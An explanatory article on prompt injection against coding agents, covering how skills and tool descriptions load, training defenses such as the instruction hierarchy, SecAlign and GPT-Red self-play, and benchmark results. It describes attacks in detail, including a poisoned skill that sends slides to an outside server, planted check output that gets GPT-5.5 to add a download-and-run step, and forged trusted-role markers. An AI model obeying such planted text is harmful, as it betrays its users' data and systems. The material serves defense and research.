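# Prompt injection training in coding agents and its limits against poisoned tools and skills

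## How coding agents take in text, and what prompt injection is

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it finishes a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are commercial examples. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in the model's input to make the model act on it as an instruction. For example, an attacker might leave a comment in a source file asking any AI that reads it to send the project's passwords to an outside address.

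Developers train their models to ignore such instructions when they appear in web pages, emails or code. But a coding agent also reads text that it should follow even though its user did not write it. Users install skills, which are folders of instructions for particular jobs, and connect outside tools, each of which comes with a description of how to use it. Strangers write many of these skills and descriptions. An attacker who writes one can put instructions where the model normally follows them, and training it to ignore instructions in data may not help much there. How much it helps depends partly on what the agent reads and where each piece comes from.

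### From the prompt to the finished file

The model in an agent only takes in text and produces text. The harness, the program around the model, does everything else. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines it as the layer that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. To read a file, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a certain function. The harness runs the function and adds the output, called the tool result, to the model's input. The model then processes the entire longer input and produces its next step. The space for this input is the context window, which developers measure in tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with.

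Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) based their experiments in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* on a user asking Claude Code to change a slide in a presentation. They placed Anthropic's published presentation skill in the project folder.

The model's input already contains text before the user types anything. It starts with the system prompt, where Anthropic sets out how the model should behave and use its tools. The harness adds the working directory, the operating system, the names of any connected tools, and the name and description of every installed skill. It also loads notes the model saved in earlier sessions and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing project instructions from the user or team. Anthropic now lets AGENTS.md, the file that Codex and other agents read, load in place of CLAUDE.md. The representative figures in Anthropic's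 *Explore the context window* put this startup text at about 7,850 tokens, including 4,200 for the system prompt and 1,800 for the project's CLAUDE.md, while the user's first request adds 45. None of the startup text appears in the user's terminal.

When the user sends the request, the model matches it against the skill descriptions, selects the presentation skill, and loads the skill's main file, SKILL.md, which adds the skill author's instructions to the input. These instructions may point to another reference file, which the model reads in the same way, or to a script, which it runs. The model also opens the presentation, which adds the text of the slides to the input. That text may have been written by the user, a colleague, or a client. The model then runs Python commands to make the change, reads their output, and writes a short summary for the user. In the experiment, Claude Code asked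 for permission once to use the skill and twice to execute Python commands.

The user wrote only one sentence of this text and saw little of the rest. Anthropic notes that when the model reads a 2,400-token source file, the terminal shows a single line with the file's name.

### How skills load

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares a skill to an onboarding guide for a new hire. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file and, optionally, reference files and scripts. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, and Codex and Gemini CLI follow it.

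A user may have dozens of skills but need only one, so the harness does not load them all in full. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the system prompt initially contains only each skill's name and description, which take up roughly 100 tokens per skill. The body of SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens, enters the context window when the user's request matches the description. Reference files are loaded only when the model opens them. The model runs scripts through the shell and receives only their output. Their code never enters the context window, so the model normally executes a script without having read it.

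The other two harnesses differ in details. Codex starts with each skill's name, description and file path. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, it limits this list to about 2% of the context window and shortens descriptions first when a user has installed too many skills. In Gemini CLI, the model has to call a special tool to activate a skill, and the user then sees a confirmation prompt with the skill's name, its purpose and the folder it will be able to read. If the user approves, Gemini CLI adds the skill's body to the conversation. According to Google's *Agent Skills*, the harness then instructs the model to prioritize the skill's guidance "within reason", a limit the model has to judge for itself.

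When a skill is loaded, Claude Code adds its body to the conversation as a single message, which remains for the rest of the session. If the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary and re-attaches the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total. Besides writing instructions, skill authors can embed a shell command in SKILL.md. The harness runs the command first, and the model sees only its output. Authors can also list tools that the model may use without asking the user while the skill is active. For skills that come with a project, this permission takes effect only after the user has accepted a dialog saying that they trust the folder.

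### Which text the agent should obey

Claude Code loads its core built-in tools, such as those for reading files and running shell commands, at the start. Many other tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services such as databases or issue trackers. The MCP server, the program that provides these tools, supplies each tool's name, a schema of its inputs, and a tool description, from which the model learns what the tool does and how to call it. Full definitions for fifty tools can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, so Anthropic withholds them by default and has the model search for the tools it needs, loading up to five of the best matches at a time.

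The table sets these channels side by side. Loading times follow Claude Code where the harnesses differ.

| Channel | Usual author | When it loads | Should the agent obey it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer of the harness | Start of the session | Yes |
| User message | The user | When the user sends it | Yes |
| Project instruction file (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md) | The user, or anyone who can commit to the project | Start of the session; files in subfolders when the agent reads there | Yes, as standing guidance |
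| Skill description | The skill's author | Start of the session, in the system prompt | Only as a guide to when the skill applies |
| Skill body | The skill's author | When the model selects the skill or the user invokes it | Yes, for the task at hand |
| Skill script | The skill's author | The code never loads; its output does, after a run | The agent should run it where the skill body calls for it |
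| Tool description | The tool's developer | Start of the session for core built-in tools, on demand for most MCP tools | Yes, on how to use the tool |
| Tool result | Whoever wrote the content that the tool returned | After the call | No, it is data |
| Repository file | Anyone who can commit to the project | When the agent opens it | No, it is data |

The last column describes what developers and users intend, but some of its entries have exceptions. A README file is data, yet an agent that has to build the project should probably use the build commands in it. Tool descriptions present the opposite problem, because a model needs a tool's description to call the tool, even though the description may not be trustworthy. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires clients to treat tool annotations, which are optional notes on a tool's behavior, as untrusted unless they come from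 a trusted server. The protocol's principles extend this warning to descriptions of tool behavior in general, but state that the protocol cannot enforce it.

Project instruction files guide a coding agent's model but don't guarantee that it will comply. Codex reads AGENTS.md files before it does any work and joins them in order from the top of the project downwards. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that later files override earlier ones because they appear later in the combined prompt. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* warns that the model tries to follow the file but that strict compliance is not guaranteed. To be certain of blocking an action, it recommends a setting or a hook, which the harness enforces regardless of the model's output.

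Legitimate and malicious instructions can reach the model through the same channel. In the sequence Anthropic describes for skills, the model reads SKILL.md with the same shell command it would use on any other file, and the body comes back as a tool result. A hostile web page or a source file containing planted instructions also comes back as a tool result. The model should follow the skill but not the hostile text, so it has to tell them apart by something other than the channel.

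### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison introduced the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in a post titled *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). The post discussed an example that Riley Goodside had published the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the request and write a different sentence, and GPT-3 wrote that sentence. In an early attempt at defense, Goodside also tried longer prompts that warned the model about trick instructions in the text.

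Researchers distinguish two forms of prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model, usually to get around limits set by a developer. In indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in content that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the user is the victim. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for attacks through skill files, credits the direct form to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and the indirect form to Greshake and colleagues (2023).

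A poisoned skill counts as indirect injection under this definition, since the attacker wrote it and an unsuspecting user installed it. In the presentation experiment, Schmotz and colleagues added to the skill an instruction to run a backup script, which sent the finished slides to an outside server. However, *SKILL-INJECT* treats skills as a new attack surface beyond the two older forms, and Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, put poisoned tool descriptions in a third class of protocol-level attacks. The disagreement reflects a real difference, because an instruction is out of place in an email, but in a skill it is surrounded by other instructions, nearly all of them legitimate.

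Both forms work because language models lack the strict separation between commands and data that older software can enforce. For example, a programmer can pass a user's input to a database as a parameter, separate from the query, and the database will never execute that input, even if it looks like a command. A language model receives one sequence of tokens and computes the next token from everything before it, so instructions and data, as Maloyan and Namiot put it, pass through the same neural pathway. Harnesses insert markers to show where the user's message ends and a tool result begins, but those markers are also tokens, and they affect the output only as far as the model has learned to respond to them.

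Training can strengthen that response, for example by teaching the model an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority. But the model learns only a tendency, which fails some of the time, so the practical question for any given model is how often it fails.

### How researchers measure success

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Scenario-level success is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds. The two can differ widely. Suppose a tester runs ten scenarios five times each, and the attack succeeds in five of the fifty runs. The ASR is 10%. Scenario-level success is also 10% if all five successes were in one scenario, but 50% if they were in five different scenarios.

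*SKILL-INJECT* uses both kinds of count for its plainly harmful instructions. One figure pools every run. The other is the fraction of injections that succeed in at least one of five runs, which differ in the skill, the position of the malicious line and the user's task. With this second count, Schmotz and colleagues in effect give the attacker five different tries, so it should not be compared directly with another study's per-attempt rate.

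A skill's body loads only when the model selects the skill, so some attacks fail because the agent never opened the poisoned file. Counting those runs makes the model look more resistant than it is. Conditional ASR is the success rate among only the runs in which the agent engaged with the file. Researchers need this rate to tell whether the model can recognize a malicious instruction, though users who want to know the overall danger need the plain rate.

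It is also possible to estimate what happens over many attempts. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1% and *k* is 200, the attacker has an 87% chance of getting through at least once, since (0.99)^200 is about 0.13. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. If training cuts *p* tenfold, to 0.1%, the chance over 200 attempts drops to about 18%, which is a large improvement but still a high risk for someone guarding passwords. Two hundred attempts is plausible because an attacker can post the same text in many places, and a popular skill may run on thousands of machines.

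The formula assumes that attempts are independent, a simplification that can make its estimate too high or too low. If an attack always works in one of a hundred scenarios and never works in the others, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, as before, but after 200 attempts on each scenario the attacker has still succeeded in only one. Real tests probably fall somewhere between this extreme and the formula, because some combinations of model, task and wording are much weaker than others, and repeating a failed attack word for word on the same model mostly produces the same failure. The formula then overstates the danger. But if an attacker studies each refusal and rewrites the text accordingly, the fiftieth attempt has a better chance than the first, so a calculation based on the first attempt's success rate will be too low.

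## How models are trained to resist injected instructions

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it to follow instructions. The second step makes the model useful, but also more likely to obey an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) compared three of Meta's Llama models that had no special protection, and the one best at following instructions had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

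Developers train models to resist injected instructions by adding examples in which the input contains an attacker's instruction. They adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it does the user's task and ignores the attacker's instruction. Their methods differ mainly in where the attacks come from and how training scores the model's response.

### The instruction hierarchy

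OpenAI's approach, described in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), ranks text by its source. System messages from an application's developer come first, then user messages, then third-party content such as search results. The paper compares the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program, including untrusted ones, with full privileges.

A lower-ranked instruction can still be legitimate. If the system message sets up a chatbot to sell cars, the chatbot should agree when a user asks it to speak Spanish but refuse when a user tells it to sell a car for one dollar. "The Instruction Hierarchy" calls the first instruction aligned and the second misaligned, and describes building different training examples for each kind.

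For aligned instructions, the team had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the target model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For most misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. Where that was impossible, they trained it to refuse.

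In the examples for indirect injection, the team treated every instruction in third-party content as misaligned. They took existing examples of a model browsing the web and had a second model plant instructions in the search results. They had trained this second model by reinforcement learning, which samples a model's outputs, scores them, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They rewarded it whenever its text misled the browsing model. The team then trained the browsing model to give the answer from the original example, which had no planted instructions. If the search results contain a basketball score and an instruction to email the conversation to a stranger, the correct answer reports only the score.

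Wallace and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and robustness rose by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests made up of requests that resemble attacks. The team had trained the model never to follow instructions it found during browsing or tool use, which they listed as a simplification they wanted to refine. That rule does little harm in a web search, but in coding it would also stop the model from following a README's build commands.

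### Preference training

Preference training gives the model a correct and a wrong answer for each example and teaches it to favor the correct one, whereas instruction hierarchy examples contain only a correct answer. Chen and colleagues, at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, published a complete preference training recipe and the resulting models under the name Meta SecAlign, which improves on an earlier method called SecAlign.

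The training method first adds a third input role for untrusted data, alongside the system and user roles. In one example, the user message asks for a recipe for whatever dish the data names. The data reads "Omelette", followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The desirable response is an omelette recipe, and the undesirable one is an answer about yoga. The undefended model generates both, writing the recipe from the input without the injected question and the yoga answer from that question alone. Both requests are harmless, so the model should ignore the yoga question only because it appears in the data role.

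Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, the loss, for each example:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the whole input (including the injected question), *y*⁺ is the desirable response and *y*⁻ is the undesirable one. Given input *x*, the model in training assigns probability π(*y* | *x*) to response *y*, and a frozen copy of the starting model assigns it π₀(*y* | *x*). Each fraction therefore measures how much more likely training has made a response. The constant β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from its starting point before the loss levels off. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

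Before training, both fractions equal 1, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the recipe and divides the probability of the yoga answer by 100. The expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 100), or about 0.53, and the loss falls to about 0.46.

A low loss does not guarantee that the model has learned the intended rule. The earlier SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction is often the user's own request, so the model ignored it and returned nothing. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the model completed 15.5% of the tasks when trained with injections only at the end, and 84.5% when they moved about half of the injections to the beginning.

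The corrected training also helped in situations it had not covered. Its 19,157 examples came from a general collection of instructions and involved no agents, yet the attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, a test in which a tool result contains an instruction to call a malicious tool. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that uses the model's own weights to search for the most effective wording. It still succeeded in 47.1% of cases, down from 98.1% for the undefended model.

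### IH-Challenge: attacks written during training

Meta SecAlign fixes its attacks before training begins, so the model never meets an attacker who responds to what it has learned. OpenAI's IH-Challenge, a dataset for reinforcement learning, generates the attacks while the model trains. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use a hierarchy of four roles: system, developer, user and tool. They define it by starting with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and going down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, then

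Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule does not block every injection. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to include a link in the summary, the two instructions are compatible, so the model would follow both unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids adding the link.

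Each task in the dataset has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for the attack, and a short Python program that grades the response. For example, a system message gives the model a secret PIN and forbids revealing it, and the program checks whether the PIN appears in the output. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect a mishandled conflict between instructions and not a lack of ability. They used programs as graders because language models make mistakes when grading. In one example they give, a model kept to its required output format, but a language model judge still ruled that the attack had succeeded.

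The dataset has four groups of tasks:

- Single-constraint tasks contain one rule, such as including a certain word, avoiding emoji or guarding a password.
- Multi-constraint tasks combine two to six such rules.
- Input-conditioned tasks ask the model to extract something from a message, such as the last city it mentions, and report it in a strict format.
- Anti-overrefusal tasks contain harmless requests that an attacker model has rewritten to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses.

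An attacker model without safety guardrails proposes a message to fill the empty slot. A testing tool inserts the message, runs the current version of the model in training (the defender), and returns the grade. The attacker can then revise the message and test it again, up to a set number of tries. The training program samples several of the defender's responses to the final message, grades them, and shifts the defender toward the ones that passed. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder to resist over time because it tests them on a steadily improving defender.

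OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behavior in difficult conversations about sensitive topics fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and on 11.7% against the trained one. Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

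The training lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary chat requests from 71% to 66%. Leaving out the anti-overrefusal tasks made the model slightly more robust, but its score for helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. When the team trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily, so the model's resistance depends partly on which attackers it was trained against.

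None of the task types that Guo and colleagues list involves a skill or a tool description. In the four examples they print in full, the rule is in a system or developer message and the attack is in a user message. The trained model still resisted every attack in an internal set of agent injections, up from 44% before training, and the example they show from this test has the attack in a tool result. Resistance therefore seems to have carried over from user messages to tool results, although both rank below the instruction the attack tried to override.

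### Adversarial training against automated attackers

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that succeeded against it or an earlier version. Google used it for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues assembled a wide range of conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email and calendars and had access to private information. Automated attackers then searched for text that would make the model send this information to an outsider, and produced many thousands of successful attacks.

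The third step was to generate a safe response to each attack. The team added a warning to the end of the prompt, telling the model not to expose private information, and kept the responses in which the attack then failed. A second model checked that each response did what the user had asked. The team then trained Gemini to give the same responses without the warning, a process called supervised fine-tuning. They also applied reinforcement learning, which does not need prepared responses.

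To test whether the training would carry over to other tools, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that misused the email tool but not on those that misused the calendar. Across three attack methods and both tools, the attack success rate fell by about 47% on average compared with Gemini 2.0. In the most successful method, a language model writes and refines attacks in plain language. Training on email attacks gave little protection against this method in the calendar, where its success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%, compared with a fall from 99.8% to 53.6% in email. Another method, which searches for strings of random-looking tokens, fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar. The comparison between models is imperfect because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0.

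OpenAI also trained the attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model of the same name that learned alongside a group of defender models, an arrangement known as self-play. Each round starts with an ordinary agent task, such as fixing a program or searching a user's files. The training system chooses a point in the task, usually a tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting an access key sent to an outside address. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Automatic checks reject a final attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering text that a real attacker could not reach. If the attack is valid, the system inserts it and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the original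 task.

During training, GPT-Red's success rate dropped whenever the defenders learned to resist one strategy and recovered when it found another. Early attacks were direct commands to ignore previous instructions. Later ones imitated the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treated the attacker's text as a plan it had already made. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Training against a varied group of defenders pushed it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust than those trained against a frozen one.

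Such an attack can look ordinary. In one of the coding examples, the agent runs a project's checks, and the output includes a planted message that the check script lacks a required step. That step would download and run an outside program. GPT-5.5 added it to the script. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red, ran the checks without adding it.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained the model on the less successful half and kept the other half for testing. It also left agentic coding out of this training to test whether resistance would carry over to that domain. On the held-out attacks, datasets and domains, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red on each production model since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's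 announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI says it also uses automated attackers to look for new kinds of injection against its Atlas browser agent, and quickly ships updates to counter them.

### What developers disclose about their products

Developers disclose less about the coding models they sell than about their research. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the company created new training data for GPT-5-Codex that followed the instruction hierarchy, and trained the model to ignore injections in the coding environment. The card lists user-provided code, websites, documentation and search results as possible sources of malicious text. The injections tested include instructions to abandon the current task or to print a certain word at the end. The card does not mention skills or tool descriptions, but OpenAI published it three months before Anthropic made the skill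 format an open standard.

OpenAI's cards for later Codex models are briefer on this point. The introductions to the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* and the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, each mention specialized safety training against prompt injections in a single sentence. The addendum's section on model-specific training discusses only cybersecurity and protecting users' data from accidental deletion. According to the card for the general GPT-5.2 model, OpenAI tested that model with attacks in the output of connectors and function calls, and the tests were splits of its training data. The training therefore included poisoned tool results.

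The fullest account concerns GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red change a single tool result or a set of non-privileged files, and assumed that it could not change privileged files such as a user's AGENTS.md. They also reasoned that a realistic attacker might control part of a web page but not the function or format of the search tool that retrieves it. These assumptions exclude poisoned project instruction files and probably poisoned tool descriptions. Their threat model does not mention skills, and it is unclear whether a SKILL.md file would count as privileged. If so, GPT-Red never attacked through one. Otherwise, some of the files it edited may have been skills, although the examples they describe are emails, web pages, documents and the output of functions and commands.

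OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not explain how OpenAI achieved this. It does credit new training techniques with making the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around its safety rules.

Google's account of Gemini 2.5 describes adversarial training in detail, but it covers a general tool-using model, and the tools it names are for office work. All the attacks it covers arrive in data that the model retrieves. Anthropic also uses adversarial training. Wallace and colleagues cite its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs. These inputs can come from human testers, other models or real attacks.

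### The boundary that training relies on

Most of these methods assume that the model should not obey text in the data part of its input. Wallace and colleagues applied this rule to search results in 2024, and Chen and colleagues applied it to everything in their data role, even a harmless question about yoga. Google's attackers and GPT-Red write only into content that the developer has classed as untrusted. The model can therefore do well in training by recognizing where an instruction came from, without judging what the instruction would do. GPT-5.6's reasoning fits this description in some of the published examples, where the model dismisses the planted text as an instruction in tool output and returns to the task.

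The assumption holds only if someone has labeled the text correctly before the model reads it. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent knows which inputs to trust, and state that their method offers no protection when the agent must work out for itself which part of the input to follow. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of how harnesses assign privileges, concludes that correct labeling becomes a security requirement, because training teaches the model to give more weight to anything under a privileged label. Ordinary training data strengthen this tendency, because models in recorded conversations nearly always obey the system prompt. Attackers can exploit it by forging the markers of a trusted role inside a tool result.

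The labels are also coarse. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level hierarchy and notes that no published training recipe had gone beyond three or four. OpenAI's four roles don't include a separate one for skills, which often arrive as tool results even though the agent is meant to follow them.

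## What the developers' own tests report

The newest figures comparing models across developers come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that an attacker given up to 15 attempts got an injected instruction past Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models did almost as well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

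Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed collection of known attacks. Developers also test their models against adaptive attackers, which search for new attacks, and the results can differ greatly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, includes both kinds of test. On an earlier version of the fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. In coding tests, 56.87% of single attempts by the strongest adaptive attacker succeeded.

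### Known attacks and new ones

In a fixed test, the tester collects attacks that have worked before and runs the same attacks against each new model. This makes models easy to compare, but a low attack success rate shows only that a model resists attacks already written, usually against older models.

Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests make defenses look stronger than they are, because a real attacker can study a defense and design an attack to get around it. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve published defenses they tested, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

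According to Anthropic, Gray Swan built its Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark with model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions. In one of them, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in coding, tool use and computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. An attack succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer to the user. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and no model resisted them all. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

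For the version in the September card, Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across models. They cover 37 scenarios and are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Models that were targets in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark, because contestants tailored many of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not in the competitions.

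The attacks had a 0.1% success rate against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 4.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% against Claude Fable 5, the previous Fable model. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other developers' models, at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Test conditions differed somewhat between companies. Gray Swan tested the recent Claude models without protections specific to injection, but with classifiers that screen for cybersecurity and biology risks. It tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards.

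Scores also change when the benchmark changes. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July card for Opus 5, which gave the model 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Two months later, Anthropic reported 0.4% and 4.8% for the same model. By then it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and begun to include answers from the substitute models that take over when a classifier blocks a request. The tracker now lists a version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the December figures there probably aren't comparable with September's either.

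OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from its automated attacker, GPT-Red. In the July results, the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, still failed 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5, so the comparison covers only the latest round of training, which seems to have added little protection against attacks from human contestants.

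OpenAI later reported that, in its own tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). These percentages can't be ranked against Gray Swan's.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a Gray Swan benchmark, however, it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly because of its results in computer use.

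### Coding tests with the Shade attacker

Anthropic's adaptive tests in coding use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and insights from human testers. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the newest models in the same scenarios without adapting it to those models. Shade gets 200 attempts per scenario, or 8,000 in total.

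The September card has results for two versions of Shade. Gray Swan trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. Each cell in the table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of the 40 scenarios with at least one success. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Injection probes are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

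| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% (29) | 0.42% (12) | 84.94% (40) | 17.00% (40) |
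| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% (4) | 0.20% (7) | 40.30% (40) | 37.51% (40) |

The older attacker's successes cluster in certain scenarios. If attempts were independent, a 2.05% chance of success per attempt would give at least one success in about 98% of scenarios after 200 attempts, but with probes on, the older attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in only 18 of 40 scenarios (45%). The stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40, even with probes on.

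Probes help some models much more than others. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate by about 77% for Fable 5.1 and 80% for Opus 5, but by only 19% for Sonnet 5 with thinking and 7% without. The Sonnet 5 figures don't seem to support Anthropic's description of the reduction as substantial across models. The probes may miss the kind of attacks that work on Sonnet 5. With probes on, Fable 5.1 has the lowest attack success rate, but the rate for Sonnet 5 with thinking is only three percentage points higher.

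Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test. Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target's system, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The 56.87% therefore doesn't measure the chance that a planted comment will take over someone's coding agent. But an attacker can pay for access to the same model and practice in private, where failed attempts alert nobody. Anthropic plans to make the stronger version its main coding test.

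Fable 5.1's weakest area also differs between the fixed benchmark and Shade. On the fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and never in tool use. With Shade, two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded in computer use, compared with 9.26% in coding for the older attacker. This is partly because a model other than Fable 5.1 answered in most of the coding attempts.

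### Which model answered

Anthropic runs a classifier on Fable 5.1 that blocks risky cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in what is called a fallback. The classifier is meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, but an injected instruction in a coding task can look enough like hacking to trigger it. Opus 4.8 then has to resist the injection. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said that, before safeguards were applied, the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection.

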